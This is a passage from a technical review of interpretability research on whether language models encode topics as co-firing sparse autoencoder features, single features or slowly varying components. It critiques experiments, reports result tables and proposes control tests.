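The match probably exceeds chance, since the labels separate visibly both in the triangle and on the team's map of the articles. But the paper reports no agreement score, so a reader can't tell how close the match is. It also has no comparison with LDA on the words of the same articles. Ordinary LDA should separate education, science and sports reports fairly well because their vocabularies are so different. The study therefore supports the statistical claim that groups of co-firing features match topics,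 but only for three easily distinguished subjects. It provides no evidence for the representational claim, because it doesn't compare the groups with words or with single features.

加藤 and 小林 found that the articles with each label formed about two dense regions on their map, and they suggest that the model's topics may be finer than human categories. At least four other explanations would also account for this pattern.

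The extra detail may come from choosing eight topics for only three labels, since with three topics the articles fell into regions that roughly matched the labels. Perplexity doesn't settle which number is right, because it measures how well the topics predict features, not whether the topics are meaningful. The authors leave the effect of the number of topics to future work. If the two sport regions are real, the same articles should still end up together when LDA runs with six or ten topics and with different random starting points.

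The frequency filter could also make topics look narrower than the labels. It can remove a feature that fires in nearly every sports article but keep one that fires only in 200 basketball articles, and the topics are then built from the features that remain.

Style is another candidate. Two of the summaries mention emotion, which suggests that LDA may have separated personal stories from factual reports within the same section. Researchers could check this by counting quotations and first-person pronouns in the two regions.

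Finally, the regions may reflect vocabulary. Articles about basketball and articles about the Olympics use different words, so word-based LDA with eight topics might split the sports section in the same way. In that case, the finer topics would come from the newspaper's text, and we would not need the neural network to explain them.

Even if none of these explanations applied, the conclusion would be too strong, because people use finer categories than the three newspaper sections. Editors and readers distinguish basketball from tennis, for example, so topics finer than SPORTS may be ordinary human topics that this dataset doesn't label.

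### Topic models with and without the language model

Zheng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) developed Mechanistic Topic Models (MTMs) because they wanted a better tool for exploring text collections. One of them is David Blei, who co-invented LDA. Their paper includes the comparison with words that the Japanese study lacks.

An MTM replaces the word counts in an existing topic model with counts of SAE features. Each topic is then a list of weights, one per feature, and people interpret it by reading short descriptions of its top features. The team took some 16,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B and filtered them by frequency and meaning, which left about 8,750. The method did poorly without this filter.

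The team built MTM versions of the topic models LDA, ETM (which places topics and words in a shared space) and BERTopic (which clusters document embeddings). They compared these with the originals and with two other neural topic models, using 50 or 100 topics per collection. The eight collections included newsgroup posts, summaries of US congressional bills, Wikipedia articles, news, business reviews, Reddit comments, poems and short stories.

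Four of the collections have labels. The NMI between topics and labels was as follows:

| Collection | Number of labels | LDA on words | LDA on features | BERTopic | BERTopic on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bills | 114 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia | 279 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reddit comments | 28 emotions | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

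Topics made of features matched human subject labels about as well as topics made of words, and sometimes worse. This is the most direct evidence so far against the representational claim, but it isn't decisive. The filter removed features described as about programming, and 20 Newsgroups includes groups on computing, so feature topics may have had an unfair disadvantage there. Feature topics matched emotion labels better than word topics did, but all the scores for that collection are close to zero.

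MTMs did much better when judged on how well their topics described a document. For each pair of methods, GPT-4.1 read 100 documents from a collection, along with the topics each method had assigned, and chose the better set. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They ran the comparisons twice for each collection, once with the leading words or features of each topic and once with a one-sentence summary of it.

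An MTM had the highest rating in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and MTMs beat their word-based versions in 42 of 48 cases. Their lead was largest for Reddit comments, poems and stories, averaging 195 points, or a win rate of about 75 per cent. The clearest exception was the congressional bills, where precise keywords beat the vaguer feature descriptions when the judge was given lists rather than summaries.

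The judge had instructions to consider emotional content and style as well as subject matter, so a method could win without giving a better account of the topic. The form of the descriptions also matters, because a list of words such as "tree, leaves, green" is harder to interpret than a phrase that describes a feature. Before the comparison, a language model also removed up to two leading items per topic that looked out of place. Applying this step to every method keeps the comparison fair but makes all the topics look more coherent than they were in the algorithms' output.

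In one study, 68 people ranked topics for Wikipedia articles and poems, shown either as lists or as summaries. Their ratings agreed well with GPT-4.1's (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95). With lists, LDA on features led LDA on words by 128 points for Wikipedia and 94 for poems. With summaries, the lead fell to 0 and 4 points. For LDA, most of the advantage of using features therefore seems to come from presenting topics as phrases instead of single words. This doesn't hold for ETM, whose feature version still led by 93 and 160 points with summaries.

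Zheng and colleagues also asked whether MTMs find new topics. They treated two topics as similar if their shares rose and fell together across documents. On bills and Wikipedia, more than 70 per cent of the topics from LDA on features had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a topic from ordinary LDA, but on Reddit comments and poems, almost none did. One new topic from the Reddit comments combines features for surprise, disbelief and strangeness.

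Some of this novelty may be noise, because LDA on words is unstable on short or abstract texts. When the team retrained it on those collections with different random seeds, the leading documents of matched topics differed by 0.77 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no overlap. A second run of LDA on words might therefore also seem to find many new topics. LDA on features was more stable, with an average difference of 0.49.

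### Steering a model towards a topic

A topic made of features can do something that a list of words can't, which is to change the language model's activations directly. The team added up the directions $d_i$ of a topic's features, weighted by their importance in the topic, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_i \beta_{k,i}\,d_i}{\left\|\sum_i \beta_{k,i}\,d_i\right\|}$$

While the model generated text, they replaced each activation's component along $s_k$ with $\lambda s_k$ at every token and in every layer, although the features came only from layer 10. A $\lambda$ of 0 removes the topic direction, and larger values push the model towards the topic.

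When steered towards a sports topic from Wikipedia and given the prompt "A text about", the model wrote about the history of a place at $\lambda = 10$, the coronavirus outbreak at 20, the basketball draft at 30 and a college basketball player at 50. Across the topics LDA found in each collection, GPT-4o mini judged a steered text the most relevant in 84 to 99 per cent of trials. Half of the candidates were steered, so chance would give 50 per cent.

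Steering made the text less natural. Perplexity rose from about 6.2 without steering to about 8 at $\lambda = 30$, and to between 11 and 20 at $\lambda = 50$. The paper describes the perplexity of the steered texts as close to normal, which is fair for weak steering, but 80 per cent of the wins came from $\lambda$ values of 30 or more.

Another test measured how $\lambda$ changed the probability of existing documents. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 made documents on the topic less probable relative to documents on other topics, and positive values usually made them more probable. With topics from LDA, the vector made from all of a topic's features had a larger effect than vectors made from its top one, five or ten. This is the result that most favours a set over a single feature.

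Moving the output towards a topic by adding the topic's direction doesn't show that the features work as a set, because each feature may push the output slightly towards the topic on its own. The right comparison would be a vector made from equally topical features that don't tend to fire together. The result from removing the direction also needs a comparison. Documents on a topic contain more of its direction than other documents do, so removing it changes their activations more. Removing an equally large component in an unrelated direction might also make those documents less probable.

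### From the collection back to the model

A topic model can describe a collection well without revealing much about the network that supplied its features. The table of firings depends on the texts, the language model and the SAE. On the bills and the Wikipedia articles, word counts alone gave nearly the same topics, so we don't need a special account of what happens inside Gemma to explain why the feature version worked there.

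The Reddit comments and poems are more informative. After preprocessing, a comment contains seven words on average, and two people can express surprise without using any of the same words. Word-based LDA can learn that those words are related only from other comments in the collection, whereas a language model has learned it from a vast amount of other text. If both comments activate a feature for surprise, the model's activations contain information that the word counts don't. But that feature links the two comments before LDA groups it with any others, so the result is evidence that single features are informative and provides little evidence about groups.

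The mixtures that LDA assigns can't be exactly what the model uses, either. LDA estimates an article's mixture from all of its tokens at once, while a language model processes them from left to right. If the money feature fires at the twentieth token of the stadium story and the council's vote comes up only at the two-hundredth, LDA uses the vote to estimate whether the money belongs to politics, but the model hasn't reached the vote when the feature fires. A topic representation the model could use would have to build up token by token, and neither study looks at how the features develop over an article.

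## Could a topic be encoded by one feature, or by a slowly changing component, instead?

LDA builds topics out of features, but *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, ICML 2026) argues that an SAE is already a topic model and that each of its features is a small topic. If this is right, grouping features merges small topics into larger ones, and a single feature may be enough to encode some topics.

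### From a topic model to the SAE's loss

LDA imagines a process that writes a document one word at a time. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with directions in space, so that the process produces a document's embedding:

1. Choose the document's mixture of topics, as in LDA.
2. Choose how many contributions the embedding will have.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to the mixture, then a direction close to that topic's main direction, and a strength.
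4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add a little random noise.

They then make three assumptions. The first is that the embedding consists of very many tiny contributions, so a topic's total strength can vary smoothly. The second is that all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction. The third is that once the document's mixture is fixed, the strength of one topic gives no information about the strength of any other.

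Under these assumptions, an embedding $D$ is a weighted sum of topic directions plus noise. If $W$ holds one direction per column and $a_k$ is the total strength of topic $k$, which can't be negative, then

$$D = Wa + \varepsilon$$

Apart from a fixed offset, this is what an SAE's decoder computes. To find a document's topics, we look for the strengths that are most probable given its embedding. With an exponential distribution for the total strength and no preference for any particular mixture, these are the strengths that minimise

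$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|D - Wa\|^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k$$

The left-hand term comes from the noise, which has variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is usually small, a large reconstruction error is improbable. The right-hand term comes from the exponential distribution, which makes large total strengths improbable, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability falls as the total grows. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of loss, with an L1 penalty. In this reading, training finds the topic directions, and the encoder estimates each document's topic strengths.

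An appendix gives a similar argument for TopK SAEs. It replaces the assumption about tiny contributions with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Neither version exactly covers Gemma Scope, whose loss penalizes the number of active features, though the TopK argument comes close.

One step in the derivation is imprecise. Because the contributions are random, a document whose mixture is half sport may get more or less than half of its strength from sport. Girrbach and Akata ignore this difference, which is reasonable when a parameter they call $\kappa$ is large. But they set $\kappa$ to 1 to get the usual SAE loss, and at that value the actual share of sport in an even mixture of two topics has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The loss still follows from a simpler model that generates the total strength and the shares directly, but its connection to LDA's piece-by-piece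 process is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The mathematics also doesn't show that the directions are topics in the ordinary sense, because it would apply equally well to components for sentence length or sarcasm. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings contain information about sentiment, length and style.

### Small topics that combine

On this account, the story about the midfielder might combine small topics for football, injuries and contracts. A broad subject could therefore still correspond to several features, as in the co-firing hypothesis, but each feature would have its own theme, and a common enough subject could have a feature to itself.

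The independence assumption is harder to reconcile with co-firing. If strengths are independent once the mixture is fixed, only the mixture can make the score and injury features fire together. But LDA's distribution of mixtures has no setting that makes two particular topics likely to appear in the same document. A larger share for one leaves less for the others. A group of features that regularly co-fire would therefore be a sign that the independence assumption doesn't fit the data. Girrbach and Akata suggest that SAEs with hierarchical features could relax it.

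The loss doesn't prevent features from firing together, since the documents affect the result too, but it does influence which features remain separate. Suppose two components have perpendicular directions and always appear together, each with a strength of 1. Two features would rebuild the embedding with a total strength of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them would rebuild it equally well with a strength of 1.41, and therefore a smaller penalty. An SAE with this loss will therefore tend to use one feature for components that always appear together, and separate features for those that appear together only sometimes. If the components of a topic almost always appeared together, we should expect a single feature for the topic rather than a group of co-occurring features.

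### How good are the merged topics?

Girrbach and Akata developed a method called SAE-TM to compare SAEs with other topic models. For each document collection, they computed embeddings with a neural network called Granite-R2 and trained an SAE with 3,072 features on them. They estimated which words tend to appear in the documents where each feature is active, using a background distribution to account for words that are common everywhere. They represented each feature by a weighted average of ready-made vectors for its words, and used k-means to merge features with similar averages into topics. The number of topics can be changed without retraining the SAE.

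They tested the method on collections of newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets, ranging from 18,846 to about 1.2 million documents. They compared it with eight other neural topic models, but not with LDA.

The main measure was coherence, or how well a topic's top words belong together, as judged by the language model Phi-4. In the intruder test, Phi-4 received five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed one time in six. In the rating test, it scored the top 20 words from 0 to 100. The table shows SAE-TM and its three strongest competitors at 50 topics, averaged over the five collections.

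| Method | Intruder test, 50 topics (%) | Rating, 50 topics | Intruder test, 500 topics (%) | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.31 | 77.25 | 40.49 | 71.22 |
| TSCTM | 44.61 | 69.75 | 21.68 | 17.67 |
| CombinedTM | 40.90 | 70.24 | 31.79 | 50.77 |
| AVITM | 38.72 | 69.05 | 31.08 | 59.61 |

SAE-TM had the highest averages at every number of topics, and only TSCTM produced more varied topics. Part of its lead comes from competitors that failed on some collections. With 50 topics on the tweets, CombinedTM scored 16.80 per cent in the intruder test, no better than guessing, and its topics were nearly identical. On the newsgroup posts, where CombinedTM worked properly, it beat SAE-TM in the same test by 48.09 to 39.25 per cent with 300 topics.

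A topic can also be coherent without matching document labels. A topic made up of the days of the week would get an excellent rating, though hardly any document is about them. The experiments don't use the labels of the newsgroup posts. The closest they come to testing topics against documents is having Phi-4 judge whether a topic is relevant to a given text. Phi-4 accepted only 38.3 per cent of the topics that SAE-TM treated as active in a document, compared with 29.0 per cent for the best baseline. Some of these topics may have been only weakly active, but a reader who relied on them would often be misled.

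SAE-TM merges features whose words are similar, so its results aren't evidence for or against co-firing. Given the features of the imagined sports article, it would probably group the injury feature with medical ones and the contract feature with business ones, and neither with the score feature. An easy extension would be to merge the same features by co-firing and see which set of topics fits the newsgroup labels better.

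These SAEs also describe whole documents, so the results may not carry over to a language model's activations at single tokens. The same limitation applies to the feature families found in other text embeddings.

### How far does the best single feature get?

If a topic has its own feature, that feature should predict the topic label almost as well as the full activation does. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers on SAE features from eight language models. One of their four tasks was to classify AG News articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The others covered sentiment in film and product reviews and emotion in short texts. For each task, they picked the features whose firing gave the most information about the label and averaged each feature's values over the first 64 tokens of a text.

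With 20 features, the classifiers labelled between 77 and 83 per cent of AG News articles correctly, depending on the model. Guessing would give 25 per cent. For other numbers of features, Delisle and Tan report averages over the four tasks:

| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random features | 48.3% | 47.0% |
| Best single feature | 59.2% | 58.6% |
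| Best 20 features | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Best 100 features | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Full activation | 86.0% | 84.3% |

The jump in accuracy from one feature to 20 doesn't show that topics are encoded as sets of features, because a task with several labels would produce a jump even if each topic had only one feature. Suppose each of the four AG News labels had one perfect feature. With only the sports feature, a classifier would identify every sports article but have to guess among the other three labels, so its accuracy would be 50 per cent. With all four features, it would reach 100 per cent.

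Yes-or-no questions such as "is this article about sport?" avoid the problem. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes some. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), the benchmark turns five datasets, including AG News, into 35 yes-or-no tasks and trains classifiers on one to five features. Only the scores on news topics matter here, and an average over all 35 tasks would mix them with scores on languages, professions and product reviews.

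Even then, accuracy alone can't always tell the accounts apart. Suppose a third of all articles are about sport, and compare three imaginary dictionaries. In the first, one broad feature fires in 95 per cent of sports articles and 2 per cent of others. In another, ten features each fire in 60 per cent of sports articles and 10 per cent of others, like the score feature. In the last, ten narrow features each cover a different tenth of the sports articles and fire in only 0.1 per cent of others. If firings are otherwise independent, the best possible accuracies are:

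| Dictionary | One feature | Four features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad sport feature | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Features that co-fire on sport | 80% | 91% | 97% |
| Narrow features that rarely co-fire | 70% | 80% | 99% |

Always answering "no" would score 67 per cent. A flat line at a high level clearly favours a single feature. A rising line fits both features that co-fire and features that divide the topic between them, so we have to look at the errors to tell which it is. A narrow tennis feature almost never fires outside sport but misses most sports articles. The score feature catches more sports articles but also fires on many election results.

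Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked 113 yes-or-no questions, mainly of Gemma 2 9B, using the activation at the last token of each text. On average, classifiers got better as they used more features. But some categories came close to having a feature of their own. In a task about Italy, one feature that fires on Italian subjects had an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

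High scores for single features can be misleading, though. One feature recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English wording. Another had an AUC of 0.78 for identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers. Before concluding that a feature represents sport, one should therefore test it on articles in other languages and on sports with unusual vocabulary.

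The remaining gap between SAE features and the full activation is also only weak evidence that topics are spread over large sets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations whose true features are known. Classifiers trained directly on the activations had an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The best SAE reached only about 0.88. So even if a language model represented a topic by a single direction, the best SAE feature might still do noticeably worse than the full activation.

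These studies don't settle whether sport itself is encoded by one feature or several. I expect the answer to vary by topic, with a narrow subject such as Italy more likely to have its own feature than a category such as World, which mixes wars, elections and earthquakes.

### What changes slowly in an activation?

Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on the features of the last token alone. For Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy with 20 features fell from 80.5 to 71.5 per cent. If topic features stayed active for as long as the subject stayed the same, the last token should have done nearly as well as the average over many tokens. Either the model doesn't keep the information available at every token, or the SAE doesn't always capture it.

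*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to suspect the SAE. It shows that minimising an SAE's loss, which treats each token separately, amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent and that the number of features needed follows the same distribution at every position.

Neither assumption fits the measured activations. Combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. The activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that they accumulate information over the course of the text.

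Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

Here $D$ is a dictionary of directions, as in a standard SAE. The predictable code $z_{p,t}$ is a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, where an attention step computes the weights by comparing the current token with each earlier one. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ comes from a standard SAE applied to what the predictable part leaves unexplained. Training penalises only the novel code for using many features, so the predictable code can use many at once.

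The team trained this tool and several standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction errors were similar. To see which codes change slowly, they divided the activations into slow and fast fluctuations with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves of different lengths. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between codes matched the pattern in each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

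| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs therefore capture mostly the fast part, but they don't lose the slow part entirely.

Lubana and colleagues also used 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Similarity was generally low for standard SAE codes and novel codes. In another story, standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by wording, for instance by placing occurrences of "and" together. In chat transcripts, the predictable code separated the user's text from the assistant's.

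However, an average over earlier tokens would look smooth for almost any text. Even if the tokens' values are completely unrelated, two 50-token running averages taken ten tokens apart share 40 of their 50 values, so their correlation is 0.8. Tokens in the same event are also closer together than tokens in different events, which would make their averages more similar even if the events had no effect. The attention step is more selective than a running average, and its weights formed blocks that roughly followed parts of events. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances, and adding a running average of ordinary SAE features as a baseline, would show how much of the result comes from the averaging rather than the model's activations.

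### Is the topic in the slow part?

A slowly changing component probably encodes some of the topic, since a text's topic usually lasts longer than a sentence. But the experiments in *Priors in Time* concern events, sentence structure and speakers rather than topics. A story about a fishing trip can have five events and the same topic throughout. Before comparing tokens in the stories, the team also subtracted the average code to remove globally shared information. If they computed that average within each story, they would also have removed any topic that stayed constant throughout it.

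The closest evidence about topics is still Luo and colleagues' experiment with joined passages. Related features stayed more active when the subject stayed the same, though the SAEs in that experiment carried features forward by a different mechanism.

A more direct test would be to train classifiers to predict an article's label at words such as "the", which reveal nothing about the subject by themselves. Separate classifiers would use the predictable code, the novel code and ordinary SAE features. If the predictable code did much better than the other two, that would support the slow-component account. The predictable code should also do better than word counts from the preceding text, because a weighted average of earlier activations keeps traces of earlier words even if the model hasn't combined them into a topic.

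Testing a sports article followed by a business article would help distinguish these possibilities. A representation of the current topic should change soon after the new subject becomes clear, whereas a plain average of the preceding text would change gradually as the sports words dropped out.

A topic in the slow part could still be a set of features. At the word "contract" in the midfielder's story, the predictable code might include features for scores and injuries that had fired paragraphs earlier. The whole set would then be present at a single token, which ordinary SAE features don't guarantee. Researchers could look for such sets by clustering features that appear together in the predictable code at a single token. They would still have to show that the language model itself combines the features, because the attention step that produces the predictable code is part of the researchers'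 tool, not the model.

The answer may also depend on the layer. When Lubana and colleagues trained their tool on layer 26 of a Llama model, about 81 per cent of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that a model discards context it no longer needs as it gets closer to choosing the next token, and that standard SAEs may suit late layers better. Li and colleagues found their broad clusters about halfway through Gemma 2 2B, while 加藤 and 小林 looked for topics at layer 19 of 26. A slowly changing topic component could be easy to find halfway through a model and much weaker by layer 19, so failing to find one in a late layer wouldn't rule it out in an earlier one.

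## Could the clusters come from the text or the sparse autoencoder, and not from the model?

A cluster of features that only detect words such as "hamstring" and "midfielder" may match the label SPORTS quite well, even though the language model has merely recognised words. The sparse autoencoder can also create or break up clusters, because its width and sparsity determine which features exist and how many fire at once.

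### If features only detect words

One standard control uses word-count classifiers to check whether clusters predict topic labels better than words do. Researchers can also test directly whether word co-occurrence explains the clusters. Using half of a text collection, they list the tokens on which each feature usually fires. In the other half, they pair each feature with an artificial one that fires wherever any of those tokens appears, regardless of context. If clustering the artificial features gives nearly the same groups as clustering the real ones, word statistics are enough to explain the groups.

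The outcome would probably depend on the texts, because Zheng and colleagues' feature topics largely resembled word topics for congressional bills but not for poems.

Words with several meanings are especially useful for this test, because the twin of a feature for football pitches would also fire on sales pitches. Clarke and colleagues found five features in GPT-2 Small that fire mainly on "how" but respond to different uses of it. Some fire when it introduces a question, others when it expresses degree ("how difficult this issue is") or manner ("how to secure the facility"). A word count doesn't distinguish these uses, so features can contain more information than word counts do. But the one or two words before "how" are probably enough to tell the uses apart, so the example doesn't show that features respond to a subject mentioned several sentences earlier.

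To test that, one could put the sentence "The club has until Friday to decide" after a paragraph about football and after one about a nightclub's licence. If sport features fire on the sentence only after the football paragraph, they respond to the topic rather than to the sentence's words. Luo and colleagues' experiment with joined exam passages was close to this design, but it used modified SAEs.

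Another option is to run the model on each sentence of an article separately, then combine the feature firings into one row for the article. If these rows give the same clusters as rows from running it on whole articles, the features go together because writers put those sentences in the same article. The clusters would then not depend on the model's use of context from other sentences, though the features might still depend on context within a sentence.

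Shuffling the words of each article removes grammar and phrases but keeps the word counts. If a cluster survives, the words alone are enough to produce it. A cluster's disappearance is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is so unlike the model's training data that features might stop firing for reasons unrelated to topics. Shuffling whole sentences instead disrupts the text less.

Researchers can also replace the language model with an untrained one, whose weights are random. Its activations still depend on the text, because each token has its own random starting vector and random attention mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens. An SAE trained on these activations could find features for particular words, and those words would appear together in articles on the same topic. If the resulting clusters matched the labels as well as those from the trained model, the match would not be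 evidence of anything the trained model has learned.

For a fair comparison, the two SAEs need the same width, a similar L0, and features that fire about equally often. A useful variant keeps the trained model's token vectors and randomises only the layers. Trained token vectors already place related words such as "hamstring" and "ligament" near each other, so this variant separates what the model has learned about single words from what it computes with them in context.

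### Clusters that follow a collection's formatting

Features can also fire together because of a quirk in the sample of texts. If most of the sports articles in a collection date from spring 2020, features for viruses and lockdowns will fire alongside features for football. The resulting cluster will match SPORTS in this collection but not in one from 2015.

Some clusters in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) may come from the text or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than the model. The researchers took 30,000 snippets from the Pile, cut each to 100 characters and recorded which SAE features were active at every token in Gemma 3 270M. To compare two snippets, they matched each token in one with the token in the other that shared the most active features, then averaged the number of shared features in both directions. Snippets that shared at least 25 features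 on average with a chosen snippet formed its cluster. These are clusters of texts rather than features, but they test the related idea that texts on the same subject activate similar sets of features.

Many of the clusters are easy to interpret. One contains reports on political conferences, and another contains encyclopaedia entries that list the meanings of a name, such as "City Building may refer to". In the encyclopaedia cluster, the overlap was greatest on the names, which differ between entries, and not on "may refer to", which every entry contains. In a cluster of mathematics exercises, the overlap was greatest on the digits, although every exercise contained the word "Suppose". Shared words therefore don't fully explain these last two clusters.

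Formatting in the text might explain some of the clusters. All ten of the encyclopaedia entries printed in the paper begin with the title written twice without a space, as in "AirjackAirjack may refer to". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the repeated title can't reflect the phrase that follows. The features shared at that point may just respond to a doubled title. In a cluster about Donald Trump, five of the ten printed snippets contain a politician's name twice in a row, with a piece of another headline attached. Both patterns look like they came from converting web pages to plain text.

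If a news website's text contains doubled names and the site covers mostly US politics, features for doubled names will co-fire with features for politicians, and the cluster will predict the label POLITICS. Cleaning the text and testing the same cluster on another publisher's articles would show whether this is happening. Bolik and colleagues offer the clusters only as qualitative evidence, which seems right because they don't compare the clusters with ones based on shared words. Their similarity score also counts features that fire in almost any text. The SAE was designed for an average of 60 to 150 active features per token, so some of the 25 shared features may have little to do with the subject.

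### Why clusters shrink in wider dictionaries

Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 49,152 features. As the width increased, features fired together on the same token less often and the clusters became smaller. The language model was the same throughout, so these changes come from the SAE.

Part of the decline occurs because wider SAEs have more possible pairs of features. If 30 features fire on each token, they form 435 pairs. With 768 features, an average pair would fire together once every 677 tokens, but with 49,152 features it would do so only once every 2.8 million, which is more than the roughly two million tokens in the sample. Clarke and colleagues therefore also compared the counts with those expected if features fired independently. In every SAE, many pairs fired together less often than expected and some more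 often, but pairs that exceeded the expected count became rarer as the width increased.

The cluster sizes are harder to compare because the team capped each cluster at 200 features, which could make the affinity cut-off differ from one width to the next. A fixed cut-off, or one based on shuffled firings, would show more clearly how much the clusters shrink.

To explain the trend, Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have separate features for "red" and "circle", which fire together on a red circle. A larger SAE would have room for a single "red circle" feature, so the co-firing would disappear. Some of their clusters do look like such combinations. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on the phrases in between. The "some of" feature is stronger for "many of" and the "all of" feature is stronger for "almost all of", a difference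 that would be lost by recording only whether each feature fires.

Most of the clusters the team describes involve grammar or position rather than topics. Besides the cluster for positions in web addresses, one distinguishes types of owner before an apostrophe, such as a named person, an unnamed person or an object. But the team searched for interpretable examples and did not go through every cluster, so we don't know how common such clusters are.

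### Splitting and absorption

Clarke and colleagues counted only features that fire on the same token, so their results may not apply to document-length windows. A single feature can replace "red" and "circle" because one activation contains both properties, but it can't replace the score and injury features of the imagined sports article, which fire on different tokens. Features can therefore still co-fire across a document in a very wide SAE.

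A topic cluster may become difficult to detect, however, because of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. At the firing rates of the imagined sports article, the score and injury features have a phi of 0.28. Suppose a wider SAE splits each into ten features that fire a tenth as often, such as separate features for football scores and tennis scores. If these fire independently once the topic is fixed, a narrow score feature and a narrow injury feature still co-fire 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, but their phi is only 0.02. A clustering algorithm with a fixed phi cut-off between these two values would find a sport cluster in the first SAE and none in the second, although the language model is identical.

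Feature absorption can hide co-firing even between a general feature and a specific one. It occurs when the specific feature also encodes the general concept, so the general feature does not fire on some of the tokens it should cover.

The SAE's loss encourages this. Suppose football tokens contain a "sport" direction, while tennis tokens contain both a "sport" and a "tennis" direction, at right angles and equally strong. With one feature for each direction, a tennis token needs two features, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.2. If the tennis feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the tennis token by itself, and the penalty is only 0.1. The sport feature then fires on football tokens but not on tennis tokens.

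Suppose 300 of 1,000 single-token windows are about sport, and 30 of those are about tennis. If the sport feature fires in all 300, its phi with the tennis feature is 0.27. After absorption, the sport feature fires only in the 270 sport windows that aren't about tennis, so phi drops to −0.11. A method that groups features by co-firing would put the two in different clusters, even though every tennis text is also a sports text. Longer windows reduce the problem if the sport feature still fires on other words in tennis articles, such as "championship".

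Clarke and colleagues found a possible case among number words. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the features for "two" to "ten" form a cluster that leaves out "one". The team trained a classifier to recognise the words from "one" to "ten" and compared its direction in activation space with those of the SAE features. The feature for "one" was the closest match, yet it rarely fired with the others. The team suggests absorption as a cause but didn't test this. Similarly, the cluster for months in GPT-2 Small lacked May, although the SAE had a feature that seemed to represent it.

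### Can an SAE separate features that usually appear together?

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that an SAE can always find the members of a set. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) treats each activation as a sum of a few directions with nonnegative weights. In the paper's example, a model about to predict "burglary" combines a direction for "muddy footprint" with one for "broken window". The true directions and weights are unknown, and an SAE has to recover the directions from many such sums.

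Chen and colleagues developed a training method that adjusts each feature's offset so that the feature fires sparsely but doesn't stop firing altogether. They prove that this method recovers all the true directions if the data follow their statistical model and meet certain conditions. Any such proof has to assume a limit on how often features appear together. If footprints and broken windows always occurred together at equal strength, the data would contain only their sum, and no algorithm could determine whether that sum had one part or two.

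Even when the two sometimes appear separately, the lowest loss may not separate them. Take two directions at right angles with strength 1, and let $q$ be the share of activations with both, out of all activations with at least one. The remaining activations divide equally between the two. Using one feature per direction rebuilds everything exactly, and the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \lambda(1 + q)$$

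Alternatively, the SAE can use one feature for the first direction and one that points halfway between the two. The halfway feature rebuilds the combination exactly, but when only the second direction is present, the best it can do is rebuild it with a squared error of 0.5. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merged}} = \lambda + 0.25(1 - q)$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the merged version has the lower loss once $q$ exceeds about 71 per cent. This threshold falls as $\lambda$ increases. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, adding one for the combination lowers the loss at any $q$ above zero, and each of the two separate features then fires only when its direction appears alone.

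The limit applies to directions that appear together in the same activation. Features that fire on different words of an article can co-fire in every document without making the SAE's task harder. But if a language model represented sport by activating the same set of directions at every token, an SAE would tend to merge them into one feature. An SAE is therefore least likely to reveal a topic as a set when its directions are most consistently active together.

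Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so we can't check how close an SAE comes to recovering them. Chen and colleagues report that, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, their method learned more consistent features across training runs than the benchmark methods did. Consistency is useful for comparing clusters, but a merged feature could also appear in every run.

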